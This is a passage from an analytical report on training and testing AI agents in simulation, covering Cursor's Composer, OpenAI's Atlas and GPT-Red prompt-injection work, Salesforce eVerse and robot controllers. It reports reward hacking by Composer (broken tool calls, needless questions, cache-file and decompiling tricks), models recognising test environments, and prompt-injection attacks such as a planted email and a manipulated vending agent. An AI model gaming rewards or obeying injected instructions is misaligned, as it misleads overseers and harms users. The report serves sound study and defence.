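| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

Each of the three times the model changed, the failure rate on the difficult prompts and the live rate moved in opposite directions. Some of these differences may be noise, but a developer relying on the difficult prompts would have expected the wrong direction every time. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts. The researchers' formula for converting such scores into live rates, fitted to the three earlier models, predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4.

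One likely reason is that OpenAI chose prompts on which earlier models had failed. A new model can handle those well and still fail on others that nobody collected. The prompts also don't show how often real users ask such things.

Difficult cases may still be useful for comparing models as a whole. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge rate the replies of 15 models from four companies to WildChat conversations. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of the 55 pairs. Newer models tended to score better on both, which alone would produce much of this agreement. Neither method measures failures in live use.

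Replay also can't replace testing on difficult cases when failures are rare. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. Developers have to search for such failures deliberately, but the number they find doesn't measure how often users will encounter them.

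All of this evidence is about predicting failure rates. OpenAI says it has used replay to find gaps in its tests and to inform mitigations and release decisions, but the study doesn't compare a model trained on the failures that replay found with one trained without them. The results for difficult prompts suggest how such training could mislead a developer. Training a model on prompts that the previous one failed should raise its score on those prompts, but in these releases that score poorly predicted whether real users encountered the failure less often.

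## Cursor: a coding agent trained in simulation and then on live use

Nubank used simulation to choose among agents, and OpenAI used it mainly to forecast failures. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, uses it to train a model that customers work with every day. A programmer tells the agent what to do, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands. Customers can run the agent on Cursor's own model, Composer, or on models from several other companies.

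According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They first trained it further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning to train it on simulated coding tasks.

### Workspaces that match the product

Each attempt at a task runs in its own virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and contains the code the agent works on. The agent receives a request, then investigates and changes the code. The reward depends on whether the result is correct, concise and well engineered.

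Coding is unusually easy to simulate because the workspace contains real code that runs, so a language model doesn't have to make up what happens, as one did with Nubank's card records. Some tools, such as a search that finds code by meaning, rely on Cursor's servers, so the team runs a separate copy of those servers for training. A filter on internet traffic limits what the agent can affect outside the workspace.

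Cursor also deliberately makes some training workspaces differ from the product. Certain tools reject sloppy requests that the real ones would accept, which teaches the agent to be precise. A simulation that closely matches the product is therefore not always best for training, though it may be best for testing.

As in GRPO, the agent tries each task several times and training compares the attempts. But unlike Suh and colleagues, Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose all five attempts succeed and one scores 0.01 higher for neatness. Dividing would give that attempt an advantage of +2, the same as if it were the only one to succeed, so training would put as much weight on a trivial difference in style as on solving the task.

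The reward also includes a penalty for effort, which many simulated environments leave out:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, but going from 99 to 102 adds only about 0.3. The same amount of unnecessary work therefore adds more to the penalty on a quick fix than on a long project, which roughly matches how much it would bother a programmer waiting for the result.

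Even so, the agent picked up bad habits in simulation. It began writing long reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes ignored every tool except the terminal. The team watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them.

### Harder tasks, but not necessarily users' failures

Cursor trained Composer 2 mainly on common kinds of request, with more of the harder ones later. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest, and Composer has to rebuild it. The reward comes from the program's existing tests. Cursor selected and created harder tasks as Composer began to solve most of the old ones.

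This resembles training on edge cases, but a task that is hard for the agent may not be one that users often give it. Cursor doesn't report how often the failures it trained on occurred in customers' work.

The benchmark gains were large. CursorBench, the company's own test, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' real sessions with the agent. Its typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public versions of SWE-bench, and its requests are much shorter and vaguer. All scores below come from tests run in Cursor's software.

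| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to use Cursor's tools. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2. The pattern is similar for Composer 2.5, which scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 67 and 65 in their own makers' software, but lower than Composer 2.5 in Cursor's.

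That benefits people who use Cursor, and it is a reason to train an agent with the tools it will have in live use. But these scores don't isolate the effect of the simulated practice, because Composer 2 also had extra training on code. They also come from benchmarks rather than from customers' use.

### Why Cursor also trains on live use

Cursor considers the person directing the agent the hardest part of the real environment to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". They say that models that play users are promising but always introduce some error, and the comparisons on τ-bench support this.

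So Cursor added a second stage, in which the agent learns from how real users respond:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, producing billions of tokens (short pieces of text) of interactions.
2. Cursor turns their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

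The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's.

It also makes the regression check more important. A release every five hours would mean more than 140 a month. If each one made the agent 0.05 percentage points worse at some unusual task, a check of any single release would probably not detect the change, but the agent would be about 7 points worse after a month. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the loss. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

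Live training can't replace simulation, because a real user's request gets only one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, explains that an agent can attempt the same simulated request 16 or even 128 times. Repeated attempts show how often the agent succeeds and which attempts were better than usual. With only one attempt, it's hard to tell whether a user kept the agent's edit because the agent did well or because the task was easy.

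A failed attempt in simulation also wastes computing time but not a user's time. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says a model has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

The shortage of attempts matters even more for edge cases, which rarely come up in live training and yield only one noisy response each time. Developers could therefore combine the two methods by finding problems in live use and having the agent practice them in simulation.

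### The live results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report these changes from A/B testing with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and an A/B test is the right kind of comparison. But Cursor doesn't report confidence intervals, the number of users or the length of the test, so outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement could be due to chance. It also doesn't say whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. If 10% of users originally sent a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative drop of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a drop of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%.

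The test also can't show that live training is better than more simulation, because no group of users received a version with the same amount of extra simulated training. And it doesn't measure what the original simulated training did for users, since Composer 1.5 already had that training before the live stage began.

The quicker responses could also explain some of the drop in complaints, because people may be more patient with an agent that keeps them waiting less.

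Cursor's later announcements don't settle any of this. The company reported benchmark scores for Composer 2.5, not live results. Its next model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained it on trillions of tokens of data from real developers working with agents, and then used reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Having so much real use in the training data makes it even harder to work out what simulation contributed.

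CursorBench also cannot track progress across all these models, because Cursor keeps making it harder. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on version 3.2 (tbreak), while the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on version 4.1, by Cursor's figures. The editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The figures for Composer 1.5 seem to be the only live comparison Cursor has published.

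### Two ways the agent cheated

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. Cursor had been discarding any attempt that contained one, so those attempts could never receive a bad reward.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task the agent solves 30% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training never rewards broken calls directly, but it makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, so the agent makes broken calls instead. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for a real attempt.

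In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user a question instead. The reward came partly from the agent's edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the share of responses with an edit began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

This habit could also have made one of the A/B measures look better. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 76, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10, so they keep 86% overall. If the agent asks questions instead of making half of the risky edits, users keep 81 of 90, or 90%, even though the edits themselves are no better. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran the A/B test before or after the fix, or whether it measured persistence per edit.

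Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, while real users object because they need to get something done. Each attempt at cheating can therefore alert developers to a problem they need to fix.

This is partly right, since users can notice problems that no simulator's designer thought of. But in both of these cases the live reward encouraged the cheating, and in the second, Cursor discovered it by monitoring the edit rate. Until Cursor fixed these problems, real users got broken calls and unnecessary questions. Users also can't object to what they don't see, such as a security hole in code that appears to work.

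Cursor's automated monitoring also caught Composer 2.5 cheating in simulation. In one task, where it had to rebuild a deleted feature, the agent found an old cache file that still described a missing function, and worked out the file's format to recover the description. In another, it decompiled a program, turning it back into readable code, to reconstruct part of a library. Neither trick would help much with a feature that has never existed, so an agent that relied on them would do better in simulation than with users.

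### Recognising a fake environment

Cassano, a Cursor engineer, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a model sometimes detects that it is in a simulation and tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. This is one reason Cursor makes its workspaces so similar to a user's computer.

He gives no figures or examples, so it isn't clear how often this happens with Composer or how much it affects users. His remark is consistent with OpenAI's finding that references to being tested appeared more often in its coding models' reasoning on simulated tasks than on the original ones. It is also more credible because it goes against the interests of Cursor, which depends on simulated training.

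Live training avoids the problem because there is no fake environment for the agent to recognise. The regression check before each release runs on prepared tasks, so an agent that behaved well only in tests could pass it and still fail with users. Cursor reduces this risk by running its evaluations with the real editor and a fixed copy of the live servers, but the agent could still recognise a test from the tasks themselves.

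### Whether code that passes the tests is usable

Automated tests are a convenient reward because a program can run them thousands of times, but they check only what the people who wrote them thought to check. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much this matters by asking software project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review code written by agents.

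The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

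Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure:

adjusted rate = share accepted ÷ 0.68

If reviewers accepted 34% of an agent's solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. Even allowing for their inconsistency, reviewers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

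Some of the rejected code worked but was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Other changes didn't really fix the problem, or fixed it and broke something else. The difference matters for training because a user may accept ugly code, but an agent rewarded for passing tests could learn to make changes that break parts of the program the tests don't cover.

METR's figures don't measure how much of the agents' work is useless. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, though the instruction to overlook missing tests favoured the agents. The study covered only three projects, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

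It isn't clear whether the problem is shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says programmers often write them to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works may fail. METR found valid code failing the tests on only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. In training, though, the agent learns from every such case that a good solution was wrong.

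Newer benchmarks are designed to measure what maintainers want. The AI company Cognition built one, FrontierCode, with more than 20 maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours creating tasks and writing criteria for them, including whether a change would break anything else (AI Beat, 2026). On version 1.1, Grok 4.6 scored 61.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 63.6%, so even much newer models fell well short of the maintainers' standards. Criteria like these could also serve as a reward in simulated training, which would bring the reward closer to what users need than tests alone can.

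## Agents trained on failures found by automated search: ChatGPT Atlas and Salesforce eVerse

Cursor trained its agent on hard tasks without showing that users often ran into them. OpenAI and the business software company Salesforce have described a process closer to the original claim. An automated search in simulation looks for ways an agent can fail, developers train the agent on the failures it finds, and customers get the trained agent.

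OpenAI used automated search to find failures in the ChatGPT Atlas agent, then trained the agent on them. Atlas is a web browser, launched in October 2025, with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI searched for weaknesses to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or document. If the agent follows the hidden instructions instead of treating them as text to read, and the user is logged in to email or a bank, it could forward private files or send money. Most pages contain no hidden instructions, so ordinary testing would rarely reveal the problem.

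### The search behind Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop involving two models, an attacker and the browser agent:

1. The attacker writes a hidden instruction meant to make the agent do something harmful.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the instruction, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
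3. The attacker uses these to revise the instruction, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker towards attempts that succeeded.
5. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore such attacks and stick to the user's task, concentrating on those that currently work.

When an attempt fails, the attacker can tell from the agent's reasoning whether the agent never noticed the instruction or nearly obeyed it, which the failure alone wouldn't reveal. Outsiders don't see this reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will keep its own search ahead of theirs.

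In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Unlike a fixed set of difficult prompts, the attacker can also find new strategies, and OpenAI says it found some that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

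In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against these attacks. It didn't publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the training, in simulation or in live use. The same update strengthened the safeguards around the agent, so even comparing the whole product before and after the update wouldn't isolate the effect of the training. It also wouldn't compare the new agent with an untrained one, because OpenAI had already trained the model to ignore malicious instructions by the October launch, according to its security chief, Dane Stuckey (Fortune, 2025).

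OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that users would move to browsing features in ChatGPT. The later figures therefore describe OpenAI's general models, not the Atlas agent.

### A stronger attacker and the first failure rates

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor to the Atlas attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could earn its reward by ignoring every email, which would make it useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

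OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. It reports that, in tests, this training caused no regressions in the model's general abilities and didn't make it refuse legitimate requests.

The attacks did become much less successful. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack that imitates the model's reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user.

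Indirect attacks, which arrive through web pages, files or other content, are more relevant to a browser agent than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

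These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's tests, and a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed 54% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist a similar one. Most real attackers are also likely to be weaker than GPT-Red, and most pages contain no attack. The rate in live use could therefore be well above or well below 3.77% per attempt, and OpenAI hasn't published a live rate.

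It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on the search's attacks. OpenAI used increasingly strong attackers to train each main model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and each model was more robust than the last, but the models also differed in many other ways. There is no comparison with a GPT-5.6 trained identically but without GPT-Red's attacks. A drop from 95% to under 10% is far too large to come only from retesting selected failures, but some of it could come from a more capable model being better at recognising tricks.

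The 0.05% measures how well Sol resists one particular attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI tested Sol in scenarios it had kept out of training, so Sol couldn't simply have memorised the situations, but Sol had trained against the same attacker. This resembles testing a chat assistant with the simulated user it trained with, which made basic role-play look useful when people noticed no benefit. OpenAI also says that further training of its attackers has turned up new threats that break existing models.

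Tests by outsiders help with this because they don't depend on attacks that the developer thought of. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results for Anthropic's Claude models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. Neither result shows what caused the improvement.

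### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

OpenAI has published a result from live use, but it concerns attacks rather than defences. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent built by Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of the agent. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its aims: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

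This is good evidence for the first of the four steps, that failures found in simulation also occur in reality. It is weaker evidence on whether fixes carry over, because a defence has to work against every attack it meets, while an attack only has to work once. A developer could test the defence by training the vending agent against the simulated attacks, then having GPT-Red attack the real machine again. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said it was testing new safeguards, but hasn't published such a test.

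In a copy of a public attack competition, with scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red also broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, which makes it a productive source of training cases. Some human attacks may still have worked where GPT-Red failed. Trying the human attacks on models before and after training with GPT-Red would better test whether the training helps against attackers in general.

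### Salesforce's noisy calls

Salesforce announced eVerse, its simulated environment for business agents, in November 2025. Most of the difficulties it simulates are accidental, such as a bad phone line. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* divides the process into three stages.

In the first, "synthesize", software creates an artificial company with customer records and multi-step tasks. Salesforce says 90% of experts in the field rated its synthetic data as realistic or very realistic. This rating doesn't measure whether agents fail on the data as they would in real use.

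In the second stage, "measure", the agent holds simulated conversations, including phone calls with background noise, accents, poor connections and several people talking at once. *Salesforce Launches eVerse* (Semjonova, 2025) reports that developers can create a caller, such as a distracted father, and reuse that caller in hundreds or thousands of sessions. An automated judge decides whether the agent passed and, if not, whether the prompt, the action or the topic was at fault.

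The third stage, "train", uses reinforcement learning guided by human experts to fix the weaknesses. Salesforce put its phone agent, Agentforce Voice, through thousands of simulated conversations before launch and says this helped its teams find and fix errors. But it hasn't published how many errors they fixed or how often the agent fails on real calls.

In Stack Overflow's *Simulating lousy conversations*, the interviewer asks Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, why the company simulates a windy call instead of filtering out the wind. He answers that the aim is to prepare agents for unpredictable situations in general. This is plausible, but in the experiment by Bao and colleagues, agents that practised on messages with gaps handled gaps no better than agents that practised on complete messages.

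### Tracing the eVerse figures

Salesforce's most impressive figure is a rise in success on "enterprise tasks" from 19% to 88%. That is a gain of 69 percentage points, to 4.6 times the original success rate, though Salesforce calls it "69% better". The company doesn't identify the tasks or the agent, or say how many cases it tested or whether the agent had trained on them. If it had, it could have scored 88% largely by memorising the answers. Nothing indicates that the figure comes from live use.

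*Salesforce AI Research Unveils eVerse*, an article that refers to materials for analysts, also reports "roughly 70 percent retention and 60 percent generalization to new cases" but defines neither term. Retention may be the share of lessons that the agent still applies later, and generalisation the share of new cases it gets right. If so, the agent loses about three in ten lessons and fails on about four in ten new cases, and 88% would seem a poor guide to live performance. With proper definitions, these two figures would be more informative than the 88%.

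The figures from UCSF Health, a hospital system in California, come closer to real use. It is testing eVerse with an agent that answers patients' questions about bills. In its November announcement, Salesforce cites industry data that AI can fully handle only the 60–70% of healthcare enquiries that are routine. It says eVerse achieved "up to 88% coverage" in preliminary evaluations, while Savarese gives the result as 84–88% in the Stack Overflow interview. Because the 60–70% is an industry figure, comparing it with the eVerse result doesn't measure how much this agent improved. The 88% may also be the same result as the 88% for enterprise tasks, but Salesforce doesn't connect them.

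The hospital gives more modest figures. Sara Murray, UCSF Health's chief health AI officer, says in CIO's *Salesforce unveils simulation environment for training AI agents* that the agent could at first handle about 70% of questions and can now handle about 80%. UCSF Health gets around 9,000 billing enquiries a month, so a ten-point gain would mean about 900 more that don't need a person. Murray doesn't make clear whether the agent already answers all these patients or the hospital tested it on a sample of their questions.

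Coverage can also rise while more patients get a wrong answer about their bill. If the agent handles 6,300 of the 9,000 enquiries and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 126 mistakes. If coverage then rises by ten percentage points, to 7,200 enquiries, and the agent gets 3% wrong, it makes 216. UCSF Health and Salesforce don't report error rates for the pilot.

The improvement also may not come from simulation. Savarese explains that when the agent can't answer a question, it brings in a human expert, who teaches it what to do. Much of what the experts know about billing isn't written down anywhere, so a simulator couldn't have supplied it. Simulated cases might help the agent practise what it learns, but measuring how much they help would require comparing it with an agent that had the same teaching and no simulated practice. No later results from the pilot seem to be public.

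### Different searches find different failures

The value of training on simulated failures depends on which failures the search can find. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated customers that differed in how they got information. The first used software tools, such as a function that looks up an order, the second could only click through the website, and the third could do both. They talked to a shopping agent and to a customer service agent for an education company, with 100 conversations for each combination of agent, simulated customer and underlying model.

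One language model rated the agent's replies for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Another merged its criticisms into a list of distinct failures, with these totals:

| Agent being tested | Model playing the customer | Tools only | Website only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 69 | 79 |
| Shopping | Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 51 | 55 |
| Education | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 34 |
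| Education | Qwen3.5-27B | 26 | 23 | 30 |

The mixed simulator found the most failures in all four rows. The paper's claim of "up to 42%" more comes from the largest difference, 34 failures against 24. Chance could easily produce a gap that large between such small counts, but it is less likely to put the same simulator first in every row. The choice of model mattered about as much. With the shopping agent, the mixed simulator found 44% more failures running on GPT-5.4 than on Qwen3.5-27B.

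Where a simulated customer gets its information can affect whether a test reveals a failure. In one example, a customer wanted to return an item, and the agent asked for the order number. The mixed simulator gave only the number. The agent then said it couldn't find the order, when it should have asked for details to verify the account. The website-only simulator had gone through several account pages to find the number and volunteered what it had seen there, so the return went through and the test didn't reveal the failure. Lu and colleagues consider the short answer more realistic. It also fits the τ-bench comparison, in which a real person's terse reply exposed a failed lookup.

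Lu and colleagues also measured how widely each simulator exercised the agent's tools. One of their measures is

tool coverage = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ ÷ log₂ N

where N is the number of tools and qᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. The score is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. An agent with four tools that makes 70% of its calls to one and 10% to each of the others would score 0.68. For the shopping agent with GPT-5.4 as the customer, coverage was 0.57 with tools only, 0.59 with the website only and 0.62 with both, the same order as the failure counts. A developer could use this as a cheap sign that a search is stuck in one part of the agent's work.

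To compare the simulators with real customers, the researchers showed four graduate students the customer's side of 300 conversations with the education agent. A quarter came from real customers and a quarter from each of the three simulators. The students marked each customer as a person, a bot or unclear. The mixed simulator was 6.3% more likely to pass for a person than the website-only one, and 18.7% more likely than the tools-only one. In a separate rating, the mixed simulator's messages scored 2.26 out of 3 for human-likeness with the education agent and 2.04 with the shopping agent, where 2 means somewhat human-like but occasionally awkward.

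The study doesn't compare the failures that simulated customers found with those that real customers encountered. Kantharuban and Mueller found that simulators that seem more human aren't reliably better at reproducing an agent's failures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly estimate success in live use, and they didn't train either agent on the failures.

### Training before harm, and the cases a search can't produce

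The main reason for developers to train agents on simulated failures is that they would otherwise have to wait for real ones. Savarese calls it risky to let agents learn while they serve customers, and Salesforce compares agents with surgeons, who practise on models and cadavers before operating on people. The argument is stronger for Atlas, because a user whose agent has sent confidential documents to a stranger can't get them back, whereas Cursor can learn from an edit that a user simply deletes. Human testers also can't write enough attacks to train a model on. Some simulated attacks may never occur in reality, but training on them does little harm as long as the agent still does its ordinary work well.

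That is a good reason to train this way before anyone has proved that it works. It doesn't mean that a falling failure rate in the search measures how much safer users are. Suppose a share c of real attacks resembles something the search can produce. The agent fails on a share f of those and a share u of the rest:

live failure rate = c × f + (1 − c) × u

Suppose the agent fails on 20% of attacks of every kind, and the search can produce 60% of the kinds that occur. Training cuts f to 1%, so failures in the developer's tests fall by a factor of 20. If u stays the same, the live rate falls only to 8.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%). Attackers may then switch to attacks that still work. If only 20% of their attacks resemble the search's, the live rate rises to 16.2%, even though the agent has not become worse.

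Ordinary customers don't look for weaknesses in this way, so the share of cases that eVerse can simulate should be more stable. But the cases a simulator can produce still depend on its designers. In the VISTA study, tests with the mixed simulator showed that the education agent couldn't help a student whose exam page had no launch button. The researchers had included the missing button as a possible outcome in the simulated exam tool. If they hadn't thought of it, running more conversations would probably not have exposed the problem.

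Training could also lower u. An agent that learns to distrust any instruction in a web page should resist attacks it has never seen. Much of the promise of this training depends on that resistance, which the search's own success rate doesn't measure. Automated searches can also be narrow. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* warned that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. OpenAI's newer attackers seem much better, but finding what they miss would take a different search. As one remedy, OpenAI describes copying attacks it observes in real use and feeding them back into the loop.

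A second, independent search can help estimate roughly how many failures remain undiscovered. If one search finds 30 failures, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. Together the searches have found 42 different failures, so about 18 would remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same failures, which is likely when similar language models run them. Lu and colleagues report how many failures each simulator found, but not how many they had in common.

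Some security researchers doubt that better searching will solve the problem. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who says automated searches can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI accepts that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and advises people to use the agent without logging in where possible. This limits the harm from attacks the searches miss, because an agent that isn't logged in to a user's bank can't take money from the account.

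## Robots retrained on failures found in simulation

Neither OpenAI nor Salesforce has published a test of whether training on simulated failures reduced real ones. Robotics researchers can test this directly because they can use the same controller, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, in a simulator and on a physical robot. They can recreate a simulated failure in the laboratory and check whether a retrained controller avoids it.

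In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They mainly targeted a walking controller that rarely fell in real use. It came from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves.

### How the search makes a robot fall

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network, the attacker. It receives the same sensor readings as the controller and picks new disturbances many times a second:

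- a misleading walking command of up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction
- an error of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- a force of up to 15 newtons on the feet, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag

The attacker's reward at each step is

reward = −1 (while the robot stays up) + tilt + shaking + motor overload

with a weight on each of the last three terms. Those terms give the attacker something to learn from before it has caused its first fall. Shi and colleagues also tried simply reversing the controller's own reward. That attacker never made the robot fall, because it earned more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. A search finds the kind of failure its reward describes.

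Any robot will fall if something hits it hard enough, so the researchers also limited how fast the disturbances could change. Motion capture showed that the robot's real orientation errors reached almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, so the 3° limit is realistic.

Random testing rarely finds such failures. On a simpler controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, while the attacker succeeded every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

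On the physical robot, the researchers used only the misleading commands and orientation errors, since they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The attack toppled the robot both in simulation and in reality with orientation errors of up to 3°, but in neither when the errors were limited to 2°. The failure therefore began in about the same range in both settings.

### Retraining the walking controller

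Shi and colleagues then continued training the controller in simulation, with the attacker replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. They kept the share low because a controller that faces too many attacks becomes overcautious.

A new attacker, trained against the retrained controller, couldn't make it fall even with orientation errors of up to 5°. This held in simulation and on the physical robot, where an operator added further disturbances. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. The retrained controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

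The paper doesn't report how many trials were run on the physical robot (the 1,000 trials were all simulated), so readers can't calculate how much the failure rate fell. The hardware tests also didn't include a controller given the same amount of extra training on random disturbances. The study shows that a fix can carry over from simulation to a physical robot, but not how reliably.

Retraining can also leave a robot vulnerable to failures that the attacker didn't expose. In a simulated experiment with the simpler controller, the researchers let the attacker push the robot towards one side only. After they retrained the controller, a new attacker that could push both ways made the robot fall by pushing it towards the other side.

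### Later tests with counted trials

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot. The attacker is penalized for each disturbance, so it learns to strike only when the robot is vulnerable, such as when stepping from flat ground onto stairs. Training against an attacker that constantly disturbed the robot made the controller overcautious. When the attacks in training were stronger, that controller walked worse in undisturbed simulation than one trained on random disturbances.

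They tested two controllers on the physical robot, 20 times on each of five surfaces:

| Surface | Trained on random disturbances | Trained on targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
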